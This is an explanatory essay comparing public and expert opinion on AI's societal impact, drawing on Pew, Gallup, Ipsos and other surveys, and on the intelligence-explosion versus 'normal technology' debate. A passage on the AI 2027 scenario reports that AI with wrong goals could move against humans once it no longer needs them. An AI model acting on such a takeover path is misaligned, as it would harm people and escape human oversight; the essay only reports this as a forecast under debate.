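# Public and expert disagreement about AI's impact on society, and how far media incentives shape it

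## What is the disagreement about, and how could media incentives affect it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines able to do work people do by thinking, such as writing, translating and programming. Most people now use the term to mean chatbots and "agents", which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level machines, reports that AI recently converted a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also reports that AI found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system.

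The disagreement is about how AI will affect work, politics, safety and daily life. The public and the people who work on AI disagree about whether it will do good or harm, and the people who work on it disagree with one another about how much it will change. Most people encounter this debate through news outlets, online creators and advertisements, whose makers depend on audiences, owners, grants or paid campaigns for income. Each side can therefore suspect that someone is profiting from the other side's alarm or reassurance.

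### Size and goodness

The societal impact of a technology is its total effect on how people live, work and govern themselves. Pollsters and headline writers often fail to distinguish how large that effect is from whether it is good or bad.

Suppose three people disagree about AI. Rosa expects it to cure most diseases in her lifetime and eliminate dull work. Tom expects companies to lose control of AI systems, which then shut humans out of every important decision. Mei expects AI to help with her invoices and change little else. A pollster who asks whether AI will be good or bad for society will count two optimists, Rosa and Mei, and one pessimist. A pollster who asks how much AI will change society will hear "enormously" from Rosa and Tom and "a little" from Mei, and may report that most people expect a revolution. Both reports are accurate, but Rosa's view is closer to Tom's than to Mei's,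 because Rosa and Tom both expect very powerful AI and disagree only about whether the results will be good.

Karim thinks Rosa's future and Tom's are equally likely. Given the choice of "mostly good", "mostly bad" or "equally good and bad", Karim picks "equally good and bad". A neighbour who expects slightly better maps and slightly worse customer service picks the same answer.

Some researchers ask separately about the size of AI's impact and whether it will be good or bad. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a standing panel judged how large AI's impact on human society would be by 2040, and whether its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. The panelists also said whether AI would make people better or worse at solving problems, making hard decisions, thinking creatively and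 forming relationships. A person can easily expect a gain on one of those and a loss on another, so asking whether AI's effect will be good or bad involves several questions. The place and the date vary too, and someone who doubts that AI will have a large impact by 2040 may still expect one by 2090.

### The Technological Richter Scale

Several writers and survey teams describe the size of AI's impact using a scale that the American statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. The newsletter essay *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by thezvi, includes long extracts from the book. Like the earthquake scale, Silver's scale is logarithmic, so each level stands for roughly ten times the impact of the level below, and events become rarer in about the same proportion. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 4 is an invention that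 somebody pays for.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Important within its own product category | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes at the low end, the VCR near the top |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
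| 10 | Start of a new epoch for the planet | The rise of humans |

Because the steps multiply, a gap of a few levels is a large disagreement. If Rosa puts AI at level 10 and Mei at level 7, they disagree by a factor of about a thousand, although both told the pollster that AI would be good.

People assign levels on the scale by judgment, since no instrument measures them. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, among the 7s. thezvi called that absurd and rated it a low 6 at best, below the microwave oven. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, used the scale in the first round of the panel's surveys and told participants that their answers would never be scored, since the question is "inherently subjective". They pay forecasters for accuracy elsewhere in the survey, but here they could only offer prizes for the best explanations.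 The levels are useful for finding out what people mean, but much less useful as forecasts that can later be checked.

A high level on Silver's scale doesn't mean that a technology is good. He puts nuclear weapons at 9 because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. Likewise, the claim that AI's impact will rival that of human intelligence, which is level 10 on the scale, doesn't imply that the impact will be good. The only earlier event at that level is the emergence of humans, whose intelligence let them dominate the planet, and Silver's example of a second is AI taking that position from them. Both Rosa's future and Tom's would be level 10.

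The claim that AI will rival the impact of human intelligence is also stronger than the claim that it will match human ability. Genewein and colleagues describe an alternative, which they credit to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which even human-level AI turns out to be a "normal technology". Its effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. This outcome is about level 8. thezvi finds this view close to incomprehensible, arguing that making things smarter than ourselves must change more than farming or fire did. In Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, level 10 requires AI that can do nearly anything people can, including exercising judgement and taste, along with robots almost as capable at physical work and advances in materials and manufacturing. Someone who expects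 all of this except the robots would therefore stop short of level 10.

thezvi makes an observation here that is worth keeping in mind whenever someone predicts that AI will turn out fine. Most of the sensible arguments for that conclusion, on this account, are arguments that AI will never reach level 10, and few of them explain how people would come safely through a level 10. "It will be fine" often means "it will be small".

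### Words for powerful AI and for catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches people across most mental work. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it more precisely as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. P(doom), a half-joking term still in use, is a person's stated probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

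Speakers differ on what counts as doom and by when, so two people's numbers may not be comparable. There is a further trouble, which goes back to size and goodness. Suppose, to keep things simple, that catastrophe can come only from a level 10 technology. Then

p(doom) = (chance that AI reaches level 10) × (chance that it goes badly, if it does).

One person thinks there is a 50 percent chance of reaching level 10, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if it is reached. Another thinks there is a 10 percent chance of reaching level 10, and a 50 percent chance of disaster if it is reached. Both report a p(doom) of 5 percent, but they would want quite different things from a government. A journalist who quotes only the 5 percent hides their disagreement.

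### Who counts as an expert

In the broadest sense, an AI expert is anyone whose work or research concerns AI, but survey teams define the term differently. According to Murphy and colleagues, most earlier surveys went to people who had published at leading machine learning or computer science conferences. Their own panel also includes economists, AI company staff and policy researchers.

Choosing whom to count as an expert raises the question of which subject they should be expert in. Someone who trains AI models knows a great deal about what the next one might do, but may know little about how hospitals buy software or how labour markets respond to a shock. An economist has the reverse problem. Staff of AI companies are close to the evidence, but they have a conflict of interest because their employers sell the product.

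The results may also depend on who answers. Of the 719 computer scientists on an extended list, 61 joined the panel, as did 96 of 881 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues weight the replies so that the panel resembles the original list. This helps with traits they can observe, such as field, but cannot help much if worried people are more likely to respond. That happened in a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which people in theoretical AI were more likely both to reply and to worry about harm.

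Some surveys also include superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of them finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament. They earned that record on geopolitical questions over fairly short periods, and nobody yet knows how well the skill carries over to predictions about AI in 2040.

### From an incentive to a belief

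A media incentive is anything that makes one way of covering a subject more rewarding than another, such as audience, access, ownership, grants or fees. Such an incentive changes what the public believes about AI only if it changes what somebody publishes, the published material reaches people, and that material changes their minds. Each of these steps needs separate proof.

If alarming stories draw more clicks, or a foundation with firm views pays a reporter's salary, an outlet has a motive to shape what it publishes. Showing that the motive affected coverage takes a comparison, such as one outlet before and after a change of owner, or two outlets with different backers covering the same event. Even then, the backer may have picked journalists who already wrote that way, so that the money bought more of their work without changing it. The public can also influence the news. Scheufele and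 Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, explain that interest groups, policymakers and journalists can all affect the amount and character of news about an issue, but they also introduce a study by Zhou and Moy in which the public's own way of describing an issue had substantial influence on the news. An editor who prints worried stories may therefore be following an incentive created by readers who were already worried.

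Counting articles does not measure their reach. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, started from 178,172 web addresses of AI-related stories in six countries and could retrieve 31,252, because the rest were gone or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. The sample therefore covers stories people could read for free. Finding out who read them, and whether those readers already agreed with them, requires audience records or a survey of what people watch and read.

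The best evidence that reading a message changes people's beliefs comes from experiments that show the message to a randomly chosen group and withhold it from others. The next best comes from surveys that question the same people before and after they see it. The effect should last beyond the questionnaire and persist when people also see the opposite message, as they usually will outside a laboratory. Entman (1993) warned in *Framing* that a slant in a text does not guarantee an influence on its audience, because readers bring their own ideas to it.

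Small effects at each step can multiply to almost nothing. Suppose an owner's preference turns one in ten of an outlet's AI stories from neutral to alarming, three in ten adults read the outlet, and making all its AI stories alarming would turn ten in a hundred readers from unworried to worried. If the effects scale in proportion, the national change is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1, or three adults in a thousand. An ordinary poll would not detect that change, even though each step had an effect. The total could be larger if many outlets share the incentive and people see the same message for years. It could also be zero if financial incentives to alarm and to reassure cancel each other out.

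Even if every link in the chain holds, coverage can widen the gap between experts and the public only if it changes one group's views more than the other's, because experts read the news too. A profitable message may also be true. A financial incentive is a reason to check a claim, but checking it means examining the claim itself.

### Salience, agenda-setting and framing

Media coverage may change the salience of an issue, meaning how high it ranks among a person's concerns, without changing beliefs about how large or how good AI's impact will be. For example, existential risk from AI has low salience for a tenant who thinks it quite possible that AI will end in catastrophe but tells a pollster that rent, health care and schools matter more.

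Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of news coverage has on which subjects people think are important. If every bulletin for a month led with AI and jobs, more viewers might name AI as a national problem without any of them changing their view of whether it does more good than harm. The idea comes from *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, for which McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They also coded the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis in the major news items and the voters' ranking of issues correlated at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw said this did not prove the effect, because they had compared the voters as a group with the news as a whole, not each voter with what that voter had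 read. The National Association of Broadcasters, which had an interest in evidence that broadcasters are influential, partly funded the study.

Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject so that a particular reading of it comes to mind. In Entman's account, a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. If a bank replaces 500 call-centre workers with a chatbot, two reporters can cover it accurately and raise different questions. A story about the bank cutting its costs naturally leads readers to ask why its rivals are so slow, while one about the 500 families leads them to ask what the government will do for them.

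In the classic demonstration of framing, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky kept the facts identical and changed only the wording. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that 200 people would be saved under one programme, 72 percent chose it; when told that 400 would die under it, 22 percent did. News stories seldom differ only in wording. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets gave most attention to the misuse of AI by malicious people, and left-leaning ones to its social, economic and environmental costs. Readers of the two groups therefore get different information as well as different wording. Scheufele and Tewksbury object that if any such difference counts as framing, the word covers nearly every kind of persuasion. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar later made the same objection.

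Scheufele and Tewksbury suspect that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while a frame probably works only on people who pay attention to the story. If they are right, months of half-read headlines could push AI up the list of public worries without much changing opinions about how large its impact will be or whether it will be good.

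## How far apart are the public and the experts on whether AI will do good?

The most detailed comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation that surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

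### Pew's two surveys

Pew Research Center defined AI experts as people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had been an author or presenter at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading academic meeting on machine learning, the AI in Finance Summit New York, and several on ethics and government. Pew emailed 7,933 people. The first batches of invitations brought very few replies, so the researchers waited for the university term to begin, rewrote the invitation and offered a $25 gift card. About one in eight of those invited completed the survey.

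Pew's public sample is more representative than its expert sample. Pew recruits its public panel by randomly sampling home addresses and weights the answers to match the adult population in gender, race, education, party and other traits. No comparable census of AI experts exists, so Pew left their answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the experts who replied.

Both groups could say AI's impact would be very or somewhat positive, very or somewhat negative, or equally positive and negative, or that they weren't sure. The table shows the percentage who chose either positive answer. Most of the figures for particular areas of life come from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report.

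| AI's impact over 20 years on | Public, % positive | Experts, % positive | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country as a whole | 17 | 56 | 39 |
| How people do their jobs | 23 | 73 | 50 |
| The economy | 21 | 69 | 48 |
| Medical care | 44 | 84 | 40 |
| School education | 24 | 61 | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 20 | 48 | 28 |
| News | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Elections | 9 | 11 | 2 |

The two groups rank these areas in much the same order, with medical care at the top and elections at the bottom. For the country as a whole, 35 percent of the public and 15 percent of the experts expected a negative impact. That 20-point gap is about half the gap in positive answers. The remaining 49 percent of the public answered "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". So very few Americans in 2024 expected AI's impact to be positive, though most did not expect it to be negative either.

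The widest gap in the table concerns how people do their jobs, which is a separate question from how many jobs there will be. On the number of jobs, 64 percent of the public and 39 percent of the experts expected fewer in 20 years. Only 19 percent of the experts expected more, and a third thought AI would make little difference. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. More of them expected fewer truck drivers (62 percent against 33) and fewer lawyers (38 percent against 23). In both groups, 73 percent expected fewer cashiers. An expert can consistently expect AI to wipe out some occupations and make most people more productive. Such a gain in productivity seemed extremely or very likely to 74 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public.

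The public and the experts nearly agree about AI's effects on politics and information. Half the public and 61 percent of the experts expected AI to harm elections, and just over half of each group expected it to harm the news people get. About two thirds of each group were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55 percent of each were highly concerned about biased decisions. McClain and colleagues also found that 55 percent of the public and 57 percent of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Roughly six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Most of both groups had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

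### Disagreement inside the expert sample

Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The gap was much narrower in the general public, where 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women expected this. Expert women were also less likely than expert men to think AI would benefit them personally (64 percent against 81) or improve schools (42 against 68).

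The overall figure of 56 percent depends on the sample's gender mix. If the men and women answered as reported, roughly three quarters of the sample were men. An evenly split sample would have been about 50 percent positive, still about three times the public's figure.

Experts at companies and universities differed less in their general outlook on AI than in their trust in companies. Sixty-three percent of company experts and 55 percent of university experts expected AI to have a positive impact. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of company experts.

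The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI, compares experts and the public using these same Pew answers. The answers date from 2024, so the comparison can't show whether the gap has grown. Pew's 2026 surveys covered only the public, so its expert data is now two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

### American opinion from 2021 to 2026

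Every year since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the results.

| Survey | More concerned, % | Equally both, % | More excited, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
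| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out. The national figure has barely changed since, but opinion within age groups has shifted considerably. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 percent.

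*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest update to the 2024 question, from a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In that survey, 16 percent expected AI to have a positive impact over the next 20 years, one point lower than in 2024, and 40 percent expected a negative one, five points higher. The five-point rise is too large to be sampling error alone, but Pew had also changed the question to ask about "society" instead of the United States. Some people may think AI will be good for America's position in the world but bad for society, and they would answer the two versions differently.

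Pew's question about the number of jobs gives a cleaner comparison. The share of adults expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, and the share expecting more stayed at 5 percent.

Other pollsters got similar results in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 citizens about the next ten years instead of the next 20. In its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 17 percent expected a positive impact and 42 percent a negative one, so halving the period made almost no difference. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, without mentioning the future. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 percent chose more harm, 9 percent more good, and 52 percent equal amounts of each.

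Gallup's trend is also less steady than Pew's. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent by 2025, then rose almost back to 40 percent. Concern in Pew's surveys showed no similar dip. The two trends don't necessarily conflict, because a person can think AI is doing less harm than before and still feel uneasy about seeing more of it. The two polls agree about young adults. In Gallup's polling, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who answered "more harm" rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026.

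### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. In a 32-country survey by the polling company Ipsos, they were the most likely to expect AI to make their national economy worse (*Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 2026). A majority of Americans called AI's current impact on society mixed, while 35 percent called it negative and 10 percent positive. People in Canada, Australia and Great Britain were also more nervous and less excited about AI than people in the other countries surveyed. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, according to Ipsos's global results for the same year.

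Ipsos attributes the American mood to widespread distrust and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful", but this is its staff's interpretation, and the survey doesn't test it. About half of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62 percent across the 32 countries, so Americans may have seen less of the benefit. Yet they were also less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them, which suggests their pessimism is more about the job market as a whole than about their own jobs.

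### A survey in which the experts were pessimistic too

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners, who research or develop AI in universities and companies, and 212 members of the public. Among practitioners, 33 percent were favourable about AI's long-term impact on society and 51 percent were unfavourable. Among the public, 10 percent were favourable and 77 percent were unfavourable. The favourable share was 23 points higher among practitioners, but a slight majority of them were unfavourable, which is almost the reverse of what Pew found among experts.

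A random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of around 11 points, so chance can't account for the gap between 33% and 56%.

Loakman and Lin's sample wasn't random, though. They recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site for exchanging questionnaire responses, and encouraged people to pass the survey on. Between 60 and 70 percent of the respondents were European. People who volunteer for a questionnaire about AI, art and copyright probably have stronger feelings than those who ignore it, and the answers show some sign of this. Ninety percent of Loakman and Lin's public respondents opposed companies training AI on public data without explicit consent. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a British poll from 2023 in which 37 percent of the public wanted explicit permission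 to be compulsory and a quarter didn't know. The British poll offered other options, such as letting creators opt out, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

The wording differed as well. Loakman and Lin asked how people perceived AI's impact on society "to change long-term", so someone who thinks AI is good now but will become slightly less good could reasonably mark the lower half of the scale. The scale ran from one to five, with labels only at the two ends and no "not sure" option. Only 13 percent of their public respondents chose the middle, whereas 49 percent of Pew's public chose "equally" or "not sure".

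Counting only the people who took a side shows how much the missing answer options matter. Among those people, 79 percent of experts and 33 percent of the public were positive in Pew's survey, compared with 39 and 11 percent in Loakman and Lin's. The two surveys differ almost as much after this adjustment as before, so the answer options explain little of the difference. Most of the rest must come from who replied or from the other differences in wording.

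Loakman and Lin object that Pew's public respondents are unusual because they belong to a standing panel. The objection has some force, since the panel's cumulative response rate, which counts refusals at every stage of recruitment, is only 3 percent. But random recruitment and weighting make a sample more representative than an open invitation on Reddit can, and Annenberg's separate survey came within two points of Pew's. For the public, 40 percent negative is therefore a much safer estimate than 77 percent.

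### The trouble with sampling experts

There is no equivalent of the Annenberg survey for checking the expert results. The largest attempt to survey experts was by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers with AI papers in a public repository and analysed 4,260 replies from 92 countries, a quarter of them from the United States. Nine percent of these researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and 87 percent thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. In the 2023 British government survey of the public that they used for comparison, 28 percent thought the risks outweigh the benefits and 57 percent thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks.

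Counting "balanced" as a good answer raises the positive share for both experts and the public. Adding Pew's "equally positive and negative" answers to its positive ones in the same way gives 79 percent for experts and 50 percent for the public. That gap of 29 points is close to the 30 points O'Donovan and colleagues found. The gaps in negative answers are also close, at 20 points in Pew's data and 19 in O'Donovan's. The agreement is partly luck, because Pew compares American experts with the American public, while O'Donovan and colleagues compare researchers worldwide with the British public. Still, the two surveys together are better evidence than either alone that the gap among people of this kind is real and roughly this large.

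The researchers who replied may not be typical, and the teams disagree about how much this matters. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, argues in its *FAQ* that O'Donovan and colleagues used a weaker method than its own and got a response rate of 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent for the same emails, counting the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The 4 percent figure is consistent with counting only the 4,260 whose answers they used. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters and asks them for probabilities of disaster, which hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

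The surveys also define experts differently. AI Impacts invites people who publish at top AI venues (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Pew's sample, drawn from 21 conferences, included business speakers and ethicists. O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it. Loakman and Lin let people classify themselves, then dropped practitioners who rated their own knowledge low. None of these definitions is the correct one. Because the choice of conferences can change the result, a headline about what "experts believe" should name them.

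### Why might experts be more hopeful?

The gap may exist because experts know more about AI. They have read more about driverless vehicles than most people have, for instance, which may be why they were so much more likely to expect fewer truck drivers. But knowing how a system works doesn't tell anyone who will get the money it saves, and the men and women in Pew's expert sample differed by 27 points even though they presumably know comparable amounts about AI. Using AI more hasn't made the public more hopeful either. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent, on slightly different questions, while the share expecting AI to do good stayed the same. Adults under 30 are both heavy users and the most pessimistic age group. This is a weak test of whether knowledge matters, since using a chatbot teaches little about machine learning, but it counts against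 the idea that people dislike AI because they haven't used it.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that scientists have often blamed public mistrust on ignorance, and that social research has shown this explanation to be flawed. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly says in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* that people have nuanced views about what AI means for society without needing to know its technical details. Researchers and the British public picked the same top three harms from a list (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime), which supports both arguments. They differed on benefits, with 36 percent of the public and fewer than 1 percent of researchers thinking AI could have no positive impact on people's lives.

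Researchers also see risks. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who sorted people by how much risk and how much benefit they saw. The largest group of scientists, 41 percent, saw a lot of both, compared with 21 percent of the public. Only 21 percent of the scientists were straightforwardly positive. Many experts, then, differ from the public mainly in expecting both large benefits and large harms, so the disagreement is about how large AI's effects will be as well as whether they will be good.

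Experts also stand to gain more from AI. In Pew's survey, 76 percent of them expected it to benefit them personally, against 24 percent of the public, and Loakman and Lin point out that many jobs in the field are very well paid. If self-interest were the main cause of the gap, company staff should be far more optimistic than academics, but they were only eight points more so. Academics also gain from AI, though, because it attracts grants and students, so this comparison can't rule out self-interest. At least 20 percent of the experts expected a personal benefit without expecting a positive impact on the country, so they don't all assume that what is good for them is good for everyone. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that a large majority of researchers worried that benefits and risks would be shared unequally.

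The two groups may also have different things in mind when a pollster says "AI". In Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, another chapter of the 2025 report, 79 percent of experts thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day. Only 27 percent of the public thought they did so themselves. Experts probably count the software that ranks a social media feed or screens a card payment, while many other people don't. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, and 61 percent of those users found it extremely or very helpful. A third of the public had used one, and 33 percent of those users found it that helpful. Among the harms the British public picked, worse customer service came next after cybercrime, and many people have to deal with AI customer service when they don't want to.

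People's answers change when a survey names a specific use of AI. In Annenberg's survey, 17 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for the country, while 57 percent expected it to be good for medical research. But the public and experts having different uses in mind can't fully explain the gap between them, because experts were still 40 points more hopeful when Pew asked both groups about medical care. However, Pew's question didn't distinguish between medical uses as different as a radiologist's software and an insurer's automated refusals.

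## Will AI's impact rival that of human intelligence?

Pew's 39-point gap between experts and the public is about whether AI will do good. People disagree at least as much about how much it will change society, and most of the detailed answers fall into three groups. Some people expect AI to matter as much as the arrival of human intelligence did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a "normal technology" that institutions will take decades to absorb. Many economists and forecasters expect something about as important as electricity, without committing to a theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are near the economists, at about level 8 on Silver's scale, but the evidence that would prove them wrong is different from the evidence that would prove the economists wrong.

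### The argument from intelligence

The case for level 10 begins with the observation that humans run the planet without being especially strong or fast. It has four steps:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence.
2. Companies will build machines that match people at nearly all mental work.
3. Designing better machines is itself mental work, so the machines will go on improving past the human level.
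4. Anything that surpasses humans in the ability that made them dominant will change the world about as much as humans did.

The idea that machines would improve themselves goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

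Whether the explosion follows depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose the first such machine takes 12 months to design its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. The next steps take six months, then three, and so on, so any number of generations fit inside two years. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, every step takes 12 months and there is no explosion.

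*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, puts dates on this argument. In the scenario, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and is far beyond the best humans by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes what might follow. AI with the wrong goals could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If its makers got the goals right, power would by default go to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

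By the time *AI 2027* was published, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year. His co-author Eli Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted a scenario that followed events all the way through because they knew of no good one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In mid-2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier and reported more confidence in them.

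Heads of AI companies make similar claims. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In late 2024, Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, which didn't happen.

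In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute the link between intelligence and dominance. They argue that people today have much the same brains as people had before farming, and that accumulated knowledge and tools let modern humans alter the planet. On this view, AI is one more tool, and it adds to the power of the people who hold it. A defender of the intelligence argument can answer that chimpanzees had the same thousands of years and accumulated almost nothing, so building up knowledge must depend on the brain too. Thousands of copies of an AI model, working day and night and sharing what they learn, might also build up knowledge far faster than people did.

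That answer seems sound, but humans took tens of thousands of years to become dominant through their intelligence, and nobody knows how much of that time machines could skip. The argument is therefore better evidence about the impact AI could eventually have than about its impact by 2040.

### AI as normal technology

By "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean small. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, places their thesis in the line of electricity, the car and the internet, and they say themselves that a normal technology can transform a society. They offer the phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. The prediction rests on roughly this reasoning:

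1. A technology changes society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them.
2. Law, training, liability and habit set the pace of adoption, which can lag invention by decades where mistakes are costly.
3. A faster pace of invention doesn't remove those limits.
4. So AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

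Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same argument, gives an example of each stage. A language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product, and a person who makes a simple app with it is an early adopter. Adaptation comes when software becomes personal to each user. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, since a test of a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A better model also does little to speed up the steps that come after it. If software reads X-rays better than a radiologist, a company still has to build it into a hospital's systems, a regulator has to approve it, an insurer has to agree to pay for it, and the hospital has to decide what its radiologists will now do.

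AI may be able to speed its own adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that bought them, whereas an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, draft the regulator's paperwork and train the staff. AI companies are also their own first customers. If AI speeds up AI research, the company doing the research benefits without going through a regulator or insurer, and the intelligence argument needs only that to get started. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, adds that the essay it criticizes is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it doesn't make the essay's argument wrong, and wishful thinking can also favor the other side, since some people enjoy the thought of living at a turning point in history.

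In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers came round to their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, because one product shouldn't change anyone's mind about the whole course of a technology. By the same standard, one impressive model shouldn't refute their view. They also describe the dispute as a clash of worldviews, each of which can seem self-evident to the people who hold it. This suggests that both sides may find ways to explain away almost any result.

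An advocate of the thesis can reply that when AI companies use their own models to speed up research, this does not by itself change hospitals, courts and factories. The reply holds unless the resulting AI becomes so capable that it no longer needs permission or help from those institutions. The two camps disagree mostly about whether that can happen.

### Something like electricity

People who expect AI's impact to resemble electricity's base their forecast on history. Electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity after they were in wide use, and no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent a year. AI looks to them like another general-purpose technology, so their best guess is that its effect will be about as large as that of the others. They can accept that AI may surpass humans at most tasks and still doubt that the economy will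 respond on the same scale.

Past technologies are a poor comparison for AI. Electricity never did research or ran a company, and a list of past technologies leaves out the rise of humans, the only event at level 10. A forecaster 300,000 years ago who judged humans by the record of earlier apes would have been badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists did agree that AI's help with science had the most potential to raise growth. They also pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that ageing populations, trade wars and falling immigration hold growth back.

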